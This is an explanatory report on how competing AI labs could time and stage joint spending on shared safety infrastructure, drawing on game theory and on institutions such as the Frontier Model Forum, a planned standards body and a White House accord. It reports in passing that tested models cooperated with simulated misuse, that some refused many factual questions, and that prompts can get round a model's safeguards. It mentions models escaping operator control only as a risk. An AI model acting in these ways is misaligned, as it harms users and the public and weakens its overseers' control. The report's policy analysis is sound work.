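# How competing AI labs could time their joint investment in shared safety infrastructure

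## What would the labs be paying for together, and which of it could they take back?

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They compete for customers, researchers and computing power, but they run many of the same risks, such as a model helping someone mount a cyberattack or escaping its operators' control. Some of the tools for finding and reducing those risks would serve every lab. Shared safety infrastructure means the facilities, staff, data, standards and institutions that several labs pay for and use to find and reduce such risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists secure infrastructure for outside evaluation and shared incident reporting among the needs that recur across the field, and adds that investment in capabilities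 still outpaces safety work. Leading developers have had a joint non-profit, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), since 2023. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), those three companies are also planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

Suppose three labs would each gain from a secure testing facility that costs $300 million. Each can pay $100 million at the start, or it can pay $10 million at a time, checking before each new payment that the others have made the last one. The second option is a staged commitment, and each $10 million is a tranche. Paying at once gets the facility built sooner, but no lab wants to go first, because it would have $100 million in a partly funded building while the others decided whether they still wanted it. A staged commitment reduces the amount a lab could lose by paying before the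 others.

### What goes in, and what comes back out

Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, lists six possible forms of direct collaboration between labs: joint safety testing, sharing of incidents, exchange of methods, pooling of computing power, agreed pauses in development, and common standards. His concern is that fear of antitrust law keeps labs from trying them. A pause differs from the rest because the labs build nothing, and each lab gives up time instead. Pooled research funds and access for outside evaluators also belong on the list. Felstead does not sort his forms by how far a lab could reverse them, so the division below is an inference from what each contribution consists of.

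| Shared infrastructure | What a contributor puts in | What it can take back | What is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing facilities and computing power | Cash, hardware, cloud credits, engineers | Unused credits, seconded staff, the resale value of standard hardware | Construction costs, custom security work, computing time once the tests have run |
| Common evaluations | Test questions, methods, staff time | Staff, participation in later rounds | Methods and questions that rivals have read, hours worked |
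| Incident databases | Reports of failures and near misses | Future reports | Every report already filed |
| Pooled research funds | Cash | Later instalments, and unspent money if the fund's rules allow it | Grants paid out |
| Standards and auditing bodies | Fees, experts, changes to the lab's own procedures | Membership, experts, future fees | Past fees, the cost of changing procedures |
| Model access for outsiders | Accounts, permissions, a view of internal practice | The access itself, within minutes | Whatever the outsiders have learned |

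Disclosure is the most awkward contribution because a lab can't take back a secret once a rival has heard it, even if that rival leaves the next day. A lab that spends cash on a building may at least go on using the building. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) raises a similar worry about states, that building shared infrastructure on top of national systems may mean giving an adversary sensitive details of those systems. A lab can limit who receives what it discloses. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an online forum, suggests that private channels between labs could lower the commercial risk of sharing sensitive research. That seems right for embarrassing findings, but less so for commercial secrets, since the other labs are the ones a lab would want to keep them from.

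In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation exercise limited to publicly released models. Felstead suspects that fear of regulators may explain the restriction. The restriction kept the irreversible part of the exercise small, because each lab could already query the other's public models.

Model access is at the opposite end of the table from disclosure. Generally, the easier a contribution is to take back, the safer it is to offer, but the less it proves. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that backing out is either impossible or costly, and calls it credible when others believe the actor will follow through. Access that a lab can switch off without penalty isn't a commitment in this sense. In September 2026 Anthropic promised permanent, employee-level access to outside evaluators, known as embedded evaluators.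 Anthropic could still technically close their accounts, but a contract or the damage to its reputation would discourage it from doing so.

Timing also changes how much of its contribution a lab can still take back at any given moment, even if the total stays the same. A lab that pledges $120 million of computing power over a year has lost nothing on the day it signs, and has used up $30 million after three months of even use. If it instead hands over the whole sum on the first day, all $120 million is at risk from the start.

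### The ideas behind the problem

A *sunk cost* is spending that nobody can recover. If a baker buys a van and pays a painter to put her name on it, she can resell the van for most of its price, but she can't get back the painter's fee. The size of a cost doesn't determine whether it is sunk, since the van cost more than the painter's work.

A *relationship-specific investment* is worth much more if a particular partner keeps cooperating than if that partner leaves. For example, an expensive kitchen that a tenant fits into a rented flat is worth a lot to her as long as the landlord keeps renewing the lease, but next to nothing once she moves out. For a lab, security equipment designed around two rivals' systems is very specific, while a warehouse of standard chips is hardly specific because the lab can use the chips for something else.

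*Hold-up* means using a partner's sunk investment as leverage. Suppose a tenant installs a kitchen in a rented home. When the lease runs out, the landlord raises the rent by nearly the value of the kitchen, because he knows what the tenant would lose by leaving. A tenant who expects this buys a cheaper kitchen, or none. The main damage from hold-up is often that a worthwhile investment is never made, which leaves no dispute for anyone to observe.

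*Free riding* means enjoying a shared good while others pay for it. The incentive to free ride depends on the *benefit ratio* v, which is the benefit each partner receives for each dollar anyone invests in the project. If three labs each have v = 0.5, every dollar spent produces $1.50 of benefit across the three, but only 50 cents reaches the lab that paid. A lab that counts only its own benefit therefore pays nothing, even though all three would be better off if all three paid.

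Hold-up and free riding are easy to confuse because both leave one lab paying for another's advantage. Suppose Lab A builds a testing facility. If Lab B never joins but uses the test methods that the facility publishes, B is free riding, and it could do so even if A could recover all its money. Hold-up occurs if B joins, waits until A has built a secure link to B's systems, and then demands a veto over publication as a condition of staying. B's leverage then comes entirely from what A can no longer recover. Labs can address free riding by withholding the benefits from those that haven't paid. To address hold-up, they need to reduce the investment they can't recover or agree on terms before anyone builds.

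In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but when both do, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. At a concert, for example, standing up improves your view whether or not the people in front of you stand. So everyone stands, and they all have about the same view as before but are less comfortable.

In a *stag hunt*, each player does best to cooperate if the others do, but risks cooperating alone. For example, two friends agree to move a piano on Saturday. Each is glad to come if the other does, but would waste the morning if the other didn't. A *conditional pledge*, a promise that binds only if a stated number of others make the same promise, removes that risk.

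The *discount factor*, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a benefit one stage later is worth today, taking into account the chance that the cooperation survives until then. For example, a café's loyalty card promises a free coffee next month. If waiting makes the coffee worth 1 percent less and the café has a one-in-five chance of closing first, the promise is worth 0.99 × 0.8, or about 0.79 of a coffee today. A benefit of 1 in every later stage, forever, is worth δ/(1 − δ) today, which is 9 when δ is 0.9 and 1 when δ is 0.5. A lab that cheats loses this sum if its partners stop cooperating, so when δ is low, the threat of ending the cooperation does little to deter cheating.

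### Why labs underinvest, and what would change that

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019, all then at OpenAI) is an early account of why AI companies may underinvest in safety. It argues that in most industries customers, liability law and regulators push firms to make their products safe, and that each of these pressures is weaker for AI. Buyers can't judge how safe a model is, and companies and regulators can barely do so. Much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product, and the worst of it could exceed anything a company is able to pay. A later Lawfare article calls this last difficulty the judgment-proof problem and lists it as one of three causes of underinvestment, along with the race between firms and the slowness of regulation.

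Competition then reduces safety spending further. A lab spends on safety until the next dollar would do more for it elsewhere, and a race raises the return on speed. When one lab cuts its safety work to move faster, the others expect to fall behind and have a reason to cut too. The labs end up in about the positions they would have held anyway, but with more dangerous systems. Drug companies also gain from being early, yet they don't cut safety in the same way. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and markets have already made drug companies bear more of the cost of safety failures.

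The paper's argument depends on its assumption that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, though the paper concedes that late entrants often do better than pioneers. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a newer model that also depends on this advantage. In that model, when being first brings enormous rewards, each additional firm makes the race riskier, and a firm can sometimes gain by credibly committing to slower, safer development.

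All of this concerns the care each lab takes with its own models. A joint facility adds the problem of free riding, since labs that stay out still get part of the benefit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) identifies free-rider incentives as a cause of weak collective investment in safety and argues that companies cannot credibly promise to maintain their standards without outside enforcement.

Askell and colleagues reduce the problem to a game between two labs, each of which cooperates or defects. Call a lab's payoff *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects while the other cooperates, and *d* if both defect. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the other's cooperation. Cooperating is rational when

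p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

Five factors make cooperation more likely, one for each letter. Most of the examples here come from OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a plain-language companion to the paper.

- High trust raises *p*. Labs can build it by showing what they spend on safety, or by working out safety benchmarks together.
- Shared upside raises *a*, the gain when everyone does their part.
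- Low exposure raises *b*, so that cooperating alone hurts less. Electronics makers had to switch to lead-free solder to sell in the EU, and a maker that switched lost little if some other firm did not.
- Low advantage lowers *c*. A company gains nothing much from an odd USB connector, because it won't fit most devices.
- Shared downside lowers *d*. After the Three Mile Island accident the American nuclear industry created and funded its own safety inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

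Rearranging the inequality gives p(a − c) > (1 − p)(d − b). In a prisoner's dilemma, *a* is smaller than *c*, so the left side is never positive and cooperating is never rational, however much a lab trusts its partner. In a stag hunt, *a* is larger than *c*, and cooperation becomes rational once *p* passes (d − b)/[(d − b) + (a − c)]. If a = 10, c = 7, d = 2 and b = −4, a lab must be more than two-thirds sure that its partner will cooperate. If something reduces the loss from cooperating alone, so that b = −1, the threshold falls to one-half.

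A small first tranche does not by itself lower the required trust. Cutting the whole project to a tenth divides all four payoffs by ten, so the threshold stays at two-thirds. Any advantage of stages has to come from other effects. A small tranche reduces what a lab loses if it has misjudged its partner, and lets it see what the partner did before paying again. The prospect of later tranches can also make defecting today less attractive.

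Repeated interaction between labs matters for the same reason. According to Askell and colleagues, the promise of reciprocity raises the value of cooperating now and the threat of retaliation lowers the value of cheating, so a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble a stag hunt. How the labs rate the danger matters too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development earns more in every round whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players earn more per round than two safe ones (2 against 1). Over the whole race, two players who always choose safety expect 59 each, while two who never do expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. These totals are equal when the risk of disaster is about 13 percent. Below that, both players would rather race, so there is no dilemma. The 13 percent depends on that game's payoffs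 and is not an estimate for real labs, but two labs with very different estimates of the danger may likewise not be playing the same game.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) arrives at a stag hunt between rival nations in a similar way. It raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to account for the benefits of cooperation and deterrence, which makes mutual restraint the best outcome for both sides. The 5 is a judgement, and a different value could produce a different game.

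Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out some features of real cooperation. Labs can cooperate to different degrees, a lab may neglect safety without having decided to, and an agreement may be too vague for anyone to tell whether a partner has kept it. Vagueness is especially a problem for a staged commitment, because somebody has to judge at every step whether the others did their part. A wrong judgment can be harmful, since labs trust more when they see others trusting and are more likely to withdraw after another lab does. The paper therefore recommends a degree of forgiveness.

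The paper has only a few lines on the order in which labs should commit, and they concern openness. It argues that openness is more powerful if the parties can increase it gradually, because this reduces the temptation to defect at any one stage and raises each side's confidence in the other. The paper gives no model of how large the steps should be, who should go first, or what to do when one side stops. It mentions OpenAI's staged release of its GPT-2 language model in 2019 as an experiment that might make research collaboration less risky, but in that case a single company was widening access to its own model, and no rival had to match each step. A limited search found no study of how competing labs should sequence a joint investment in safety. The answer has to be pieced together from the theory of contracts and public goods, laboratory experiments on trust, and the history of industries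 whose rivals have already had to build something together.

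## Which shared safety institutions exist or are planned?

By December 2026, rival AI labs had one lasting joint organisation, the FMF, and two of them had once tested each other's models. Most of their other joint efforts were still promises or plans. The announced sums are a poor guide to how much the labs have at stake, because the largest consists mainly of credits that OpenAI and Anthropic give up only when someone uses them, while a much smaller fund pays out cash that nobody can get back.

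### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The members fund it and lend it experts. Its staff write guidance that all members can use, such as how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A member that leaves loses little beyond the fees it has already paid, because the FMF has no large, equipped facility that members co-own.

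In October 2023 the four founders and several philanthropic donors announced the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million for independent researchers who study how to test frontier models. Even if the four companies had split $10 million equally without the donors, each would have paid only $2.5 million. A grant is sunk once the researcher has spent it, but it gives the other members little leverage over the company that paid, because that company has no half-finished project to protect and can read the published results even if it leaves. Labs that never contributed can read them too, so free riding is a greater risk to the Fund than hold-up.

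The FMF's members took a different kind of risk in March 2025, when all six signed an agreement to share information about flaws that let people get round a model's safeguards, attempts to misuse or attack models, and new capabilities that could endanger the public. Suppose a Google engineer finds a prompt that makes Google's model, and probably others, explain how to build a weapon. If Google tells the other five members, they can protect their own models, but they also learn that Google's safeguards failed, and Google can't take that information back.

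An agreement to report incidents is hard to police, much harder than an agreement to pay fees. If a member sends no reports, the others can't easily tell whether it had no incidents or kept them to itself.

The members started with fees and a modest fund, and signed the agreement on sensitive information 20 months after the founding. This order fits a staged commitment but doesn't show that the early steps made the later one possible. Models also became more capable over those months, so the labs may have signed because they had more to warn each other about.

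### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results in late August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All of these models were already on sale, but each company relaxed some of the external safeguards for the other's testers, so the testers could learn more than an ordinary customer about how the models themselves behaved.

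Some findings were unflattering. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than its own models did. OpenAI reported that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made more errors. Each company had spent staff time and let a rival publish criticism of its products, and could not undo either. Because both ran their tests over the same few weeks, each soon found out whether the other would do its part.

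The access was easy to withdraw. In early August 2025, after the companies had run the tests but before they published the results, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude and accused it of violating the terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. The companies still published the results, which suggests that a small exchange between rivals can survive an unrelated dispute, though this is only one case and most of the work was already done.

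Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's summary of the month's news, reports that Elon Musk proposed a more ambitious version a year later, in September 2026, in which competing labs would test one another's models before release. Each lab would have much more to lose under this plan. A tester would learn what a rival was about to sell and roughly when. If a bad result could delay the launch, the tester would also have a reason to find one, and the model's developer would have little choice but to negotiate. An independent tester would remove that conflict of interest, and most later plans include one.

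### Hassabis's two-stage proposal

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI that the US government would back. He suggested that it could be either a partnership between the government and the companies or a self-regulator, ETV Bharat reported. Labs would at first submit new models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Testing would become compulsory once it had been shown to work.

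This staged plan deals with uncertainty about the test rather than about the other labs. Suppose a test for hacking ability wrongly flags one harmless model in five. If the test is voluntary, the labs lose some time and the testers learn to improve it. If it were compulsory from the start, the same error could keep harmless models off the market, and the labs would have good reason to oppose the whole scheme.

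In the voluntary stage, labs can be less sure whether rivals will do their part. A lab that submits its model lets outsiders study it before launch, while a competitor can avoid this scrutiny by not taking part. The lab that submits can reconsider with every new model, so at any one time it has exposed only what the testers have learned so far. It might also keep submitting models if customers or governments came to treat the test as a mark of quality.

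Much depends on who decides whether the test works well enough to become compulsory. If the labs decide, any lab that expects to fail has a reason to say that the test isn't ready. If a government decides, the labs may worry that it will make testing compulsory early, and cooperate less in the first stage to avoid hastening the second. Agreeing on a written trigger in advance would ease both problems. For example, testing could become compulsory after 20 models have gone through it and two independent laboratories have reached the same verdict on at least 18 of them.

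### What stands behind FINRA

Hassabis compared his proposed body to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises brokers in the United States. FINRA is a private non-profit that gets much of its income from its members' fees. It writes rules of conduct, examines firms, and punishes violations with penalties ranging from fines to expulsion.

FINRA can do this because federal law supports it. Nearly every broker that deals with the public has to join, so a firm can't escape the rules by resigning, and a firm that FINRA expels generally has to stop dealing with the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA and must approve most changes to its rules. A firm that thinks FINRA has punished it unfairly can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. This right of appeal is particularly important to competitors because it makes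 it harder for large members to use FINRA against small ones.

The brokers' system was itself voluntary at first. In 1938 Congress passed the Maloney Act, which let brokers form associations to police themselves under the SEC's supervision. Members of an association could give each other discounts that they refused to outsiders, so a broker that stayed out lost business. Membership stayed voluntary until 1983, when Congress made it compulsory for nearly all firms that deal with the public. FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the brokers' association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

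The history partly supports Hassabis's order of events, since a voluntary system did become compulsory. But the SEC oversaw brokers, and they had a financial reason to join from the beginning. A voluntary testing scheme for AI would need some substitute for those discounts. For example, governments might buy only from labs that take part, or insurers might charge those labs less. Without such an incentive, the labs that most need testing could stay away. The 45 years also show that a voluntary first stage can last a very long time if nobody sets an end date.

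### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

While Hassabis was making his case in public, Google was already discussing a standards body with OpenAI and Anthropic. The three companies had held several working-group meetings since July, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026), a Hong Kong news report of 14 September. It also reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thought the leading labs had to create such a body even if the US government didn't back it. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

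On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave more detail, citing unnamed people familiar with the plan. They said the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the companies modeled the body on FINRA, and that they turned to one without government oversight after a plan for federal oversight stalled. She notes that her own publication hadn't verified the story. Most of what is publicly known about SAFA's design still comes from The Information's report.

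A Chinese summary of it by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, describes the functions that SAFA would have:

- It would support tests by outsiders before a lab releases a model.
- It would write rules for how labs report safety and security incidents.
- It would spell out what labs have to do in practice to keep the voluntary promises they have already made.
- It would set the qualifications for independent auditors.

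The third of these would help with the vague agreements that worried Askell and colleagues. Suppose two labs both promise "rigorous testing before release", and one spends a weekend on it while the other spends two months. Both can claim to have kept their word. If SAFA defined the tests and the minimum time, each lab could check what the other had done before taking its next step.

The working group hasn't decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. As 李 explains, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, already tests models. Some members of the group doubt that CAISI has the resources to test increasingly complex models and want further tests in addition to CAISI's. How SAFA and CAISI would divide the work is still undecided.

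The most important open question about SAFA for the timing of investment is whether it will only write standards or also test unreleased models. An organisation that only writes standards needs an office, a staff and some experts on loan, and its founders could close it within months and lose little. One that tests unreleased models also needs secure computers, specialists in weapons and hacking, and arrangements for handling several rivals' secrets. Much of that spending could not be recovered, and some of it would be specific to the labs that took part. The founders could keep the first investment small by postponing the decision until the standards exist, but SAFA would have to rely on others' tests in the meantime, and some of its own planners think those are inadequate.

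The companies haven't announced a budget or said how they would divide the costs. They could split them equally, in proportion to revenue, or by the number of models each submits. Under an equal split, the smallest member would pay the largest share of its revenue, while a fee for each model would discourage labs from submitting models.

Membership is also unsettled. According to 李, the planners don't expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open models, but could apply SAFA's standards to them if their models became capable enough. Doing so would probably require a law. FINRA can expel a firm from its industry, but a lab that SAFA expelled, or that never joined, could keep selling its models. Stan notes that nobody has specified what enforcement powers SAFA would have. Its founders might publish the names of labs that fail its standards, or ask their business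 customers to buy only from labs that meet them, though asking customers to do this could conflict with antitrust law.

The three companies first wanted a body with a federal role. By 李's account, the White House told them to agree on standards among themselves before it would get further involved, so the industry's agreement now comes first. That order makes early investment riskier for a lab, since it may pay to build a system that the government then replaces or never supports. It may also make early investment more attractive, because the labs that take part early can shape the rules that everyone later has to follow.

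A limited search of the news from October to early December 2026 found no confirmation from the companies or a major outlet that SAFA had launched. In September the working group was still discussing candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, some of whom had not yet been approached. According to 李's summary, an anonymous source who had worked with the FMF told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new body, which may not solve the problem. SAFA's founders could answer this criticism fairly easily by publishing a budget and a list of powers.

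### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* calls it "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Under the accord, each company should monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to oversee the controls, and have an outside party assess them. A committee of independent board members at each company should receive the findings of both.

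Most of these commitments don't create shared infrastructure, since each company pays for its own staff and its own auditor. The shared part is a promise to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices. The Center for AI Safety thinks this promise could matter more than the rest if it eases the companies' worries about antitrust law. It also observes that the other commitments go little further than the leading labs' earlier promises, such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans for embedded evaluators. A company gives up little by promising what it already does, so its rivals learn little from its signature about what else it would be willing to do.

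AI Central's critical newsletter *Incumbent Advantage* says the accord's 308 words include no deadlines, named auditors or consequences for a company that does nothing. It suggests that the signatories want the accord to become law later because they already have the teams and committees that smaller competitors would have to build. The newsletter infers this motive from who would benefit, and it may be unfair to some signatories. But its point about incentives is sound. If early participants expect to write the rules, they get a private return on their investment, which makes them more willing to pay first. Competitors that had no part in writing the rules may bear the cost.

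The deadlines came about nine weeks later. On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the companies, and the White House issued a statement that CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes at some length. The wording varies in strength from one item to the next:

| Date | What the companies have undertaken | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|
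| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | "agreed to" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how they will introduce technical controls that keep models from entering other systems in unexpected ways | "agreed to" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place | "committed to" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | "will aim to" |

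The dates make the accord easier to check. Before December, a company without an auditor could say it was still looking. From January, its rivals and the press can ask for the auditor's name. The accord still isn't a staged commitment in the full sense, because no company's step depends on another's. Google has the same deadline whether or not Meta hires an auditor. But the accord is voluntary, so Google could wait for Meta anyway, and the published terms don't penalise either company for delaying.

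The companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due, and possibly before SAFA has said what qualifications an auditor needs. Suppose each of the six signs a two-year contract with a different firm in December, and each firm develops its own method. By the time someone proposes a common method, all six will have spent money on arrangements that may not fit it, and each will have a reason to argue for the method its auditor uses. Short first contracts, or contracts that allow a change of method, would give the companies less to argue over.

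According to TNOnline's *EUA*, a Brazilian news report, the signatories also agreed to coordinate their work through the FMF and stressed the need for standards for auditing internal controls. No other report of this turned up, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, the companies have chosen an existing organisation for work that overlaps with SAFA's planned role. This would save the cost of founding a new one, though xAI and Nvidia weren't among the FMF's six members when those members signed the information-sharing agreement in 2025.

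### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government has instead put public money in first. On 24 October 2026 it set out about £600 million in funding, most of it for defence against threats from AI to health and security, as CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* reported. Of this, £100 million is for an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. It could reduce the harm if someone used a model to make a pathogen, though its main job will not be to test the labs' models.

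The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which reprints the government's announcement, lists pledges from three companies that vary in how firm they are. OpenAI will provide a fixed £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide "up to" £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and "will look to" provide access to its models.

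A credit also costs the company less than its face value if the company sells its services at a profit. If it cost Anthropic 40 pence to supply what it sells for £1, £100 million in credits would cost it £40 million, or less if the Biosecurity Lab didn't use them all. Even the full £100 million (about $134 million) is only roughly 1 percent of Anthropic's operating expenses last year, which CNA puts at more than $12 billion.

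The Biosecurity Lab is at greater risk of hold-up than the companies. Its scientists may spend years building software and procedures around one company's model. If that company then withdrew its credits, raised its prices or retired the model, the scientists would have to redo much of this work, while the company would lose only the computing it had already supplied. Having two suppliers helps if the scientists can move their work between them. The government could also ask companies for at least a year's notice before they withdraw.

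As announced, neither company's contribution depends on the other's, and the government hasn't said that its own £100 million depends on either. The public money therefore removes the problem of who pays first, but the government also gives up a possible way to put pressure on the companies. It could instead release £10 million each time the companies had supplied £20 million in usable credits, and would then know much sooner if one of them was falling short. This would delay the start of the project, which may not be worthwhile because a system for detecting outbreaks early is most useful if it is running before one begins.

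The UK plans to spend £100 million on an AI biosecurity lab, though details of its remit and operations were still to come when Eastern Eye reported the plan in *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The same package gives another £120 million to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates the capabilities and risks of advanced models. Because taxpayers fund the institute, every frontier lab can benefit from it, and it can exist without the labs having to trust each other.

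### From easily withdrawn to sunk

The table below runs from the commitments a lab could most easily abandon to those it can no longer take back. The order is a judgement about how much of each contribution a lab could still withhold if it withdrew in early December 2026. It ignores size, which has little relation to how easily a lab could withdraw. The credits for the Biosecurity Lab are worth more than 25 times the $10 million announced for the AI Safety Fund, yet OpenAI and Anthropic could still withhold most of them.

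| Commitment | Who pays | What a lab could still withdraw | What is sunk, or would be | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's testing scheme | Labs, in access and staff time | Everything | What testers learn from each model | Proposed |
| SAFA | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, with no budget announced | Nearly everything | Staff time so far, and later perhaps testing facilities | In planning, launch unconfirmed |
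| White House accord | Each company, for its own team and auditor | The promise, and future audit contracts | Fees paid, new procedures, what auditors have learned | Signed, with first deadlines on 31 December |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | UK government (£100 million), OpenAI and Anthropic (up to £200 million in credits and access) | Unused credits, access, technical support | Computing already used, public money already spent | Announced, details of remit to come |
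| FMF membership | Member companies | Future fees and experts' time | Past fees and hours worked | Operating since 2023 |
| FMF information-sharing agreement | Members, in disclosures | Future reports | Every report already shared | Signed in March 2025 |
| AI Safety Fund | The FMF's four founders and philanthropic donors | Future donations | Grants already spent | Announced in October 2023 |
| Cross-testing by OpenAI and Anthropic | Each company, in staff time and access | Only participation in another round | All the work done and the findings published | Completed in August 2025 |

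## How does a lab that invests first get held up, and how do stages protect it?

Suppose Lab A can spend $60 million to build a system for testing frontier models, and the finished system would be worth $100 million to Lab B. Suppose also, for now, that A has no use for the system and no other customer. If B pays between $60 million and $100 million, both labs come out ahead, and their combined gain is $40 million.

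If A builds the whole system before B pays and can't stop B from using it, B can pay nothing, and A loses 60. A does better if it can keep the system locked until they agree on a price, but an equal split of the 100 would give it only 50, so it would still lose 10. A has spent the 60 whether or not they reach a deal, so it would rather take 50, or even 30, than get nothing. B knows this, so it has little reason to accept a price that covers A's costs first. A needs at least 60 percent of the value to break even. If it expects less, it won't build, and B loses too, since it would have been willing to pay 70 for the system.

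A contract signed in advance would solve the problem if a court could tell whether A had delivered what it promised. A court can count test questions, but it would struggle to judge whether the tests would catch a dangerous model, so B could always claim that they wouldn't.

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, called the amount at stake in a hold-up the quasi-rent, which is what an investment earns with its intended partner minus what it would earn in its next-best use. If B had agreed to pay 60, and A could sell the hardware elsewhere for 15, the quasi-rent would be 45, and B could push the price down almost to 15 before A would rather sell elsewhere. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, stressed that a firm may have many possible partners before it invests but depends on one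 of them afterwards. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, argued that when a contract can't cover every case, the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open, so ownership affects who is willing to invest. One remedy is therefore to change who owns the testing system, and another is to change when A builds and B pays.

### Building and paying in turns

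Pitchford and Snyder (2004), in *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, begin with the most severe version of the problem, in which no court can enforce an agreement and the buyer can benefit from whatever the builder has made without paying for it. A builder who has to invest everything at once therefore invests nothing. Pitchford and Snyder then let the builder invest a little, wait for the buyer to see the work and pay for it, and invest again. After each round, there is a fixed chance that the relationship ends for some outside reason.

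The buyer pays because the builder will otherwise stop. The threat to stop is only as strong as the value of the work still to come, so each tranche has to be small compared with what remains. As the project nears completion, the buyer has less to lose, so the tranches have to shrink.

Pitchford and Snyder give a numerical example in which the ideal investment is 1 unit and yields a net gain of 1. The relationship has a 10 percent chance of breaking down after each round. The builder first invests 0.20, which produces 70 percent of the possible net gain because the earliest spending is the most useful. If the relationship lasts five rounds, total investment reaches 0.49 and the net gain reaches 91 percent. With unlimited time, total investment never exceeds 0.81, but the net gain reaches 99 percent. Allowing for breakdown, the two sides can expect 90 percent of the possible net gain, whereas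 a single lump of investment would have given them nothing.

### How large can each tranche be?

A simplified version of this model gives a rule for the two labs. Suppose every dollar A spends is worth the same to B, and B benefits from each tranche as soon as A builds it. The benefit ratio v is then 100/60, or about 1.67. Each tranche is q times the size of the one before.

A has just built a tranche that cost c, and B already has the benefit of it. If B refuses to pay, it saves c and gets nothing more. If B pays, A goes on to build tranches of qc, q²c and so on, and B gains v − 1 on every dollar of them after paying A back. With the discount factor δ, the rest of the project is worth

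(v − 1)c(δq + δ²q² + …) = (v − 1)c × δq/(1 − δq)

to B. B pays when this is at least c. Dividing both sides by c and multiplying by 1 − δq gives (v − 1)δq ≥ 1 − δq, which simplifies to

**q ≥ 1/(vδ).**

If B doesn't discount the future at all (δ = 1), q must be at least 0.6. The tranches must add up to 60, so the first can be at most 60 × (1 − 0.6) = 24, followed by 14.4, 8.64 and so on. If B refuses to pay the first 24, it gives up the other 36 of work, which would have been worth 60 to it, and so loses a net gain of 24. B is therefore indifferent between paying and refusing, so in practice A would start with a little less. A never has more than 24 at risk, compared with 60 if it builds everything first.

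With δ = 0.9, q rises to two-thirds and the largest possible first tranche falls to 20. The table shows the effect of lower values of δ. The last column applies if δ reflects only the chance that the cooperation survives to the next stage, and not impatience.

| δ | Smallest q | Largest first tranche | Stages needed to build 90% | Average amount built before a breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 24 | 5 | 60 |
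| 0.9 | 0.67 | 20 | 6 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 15 | 9 | 37.5 |
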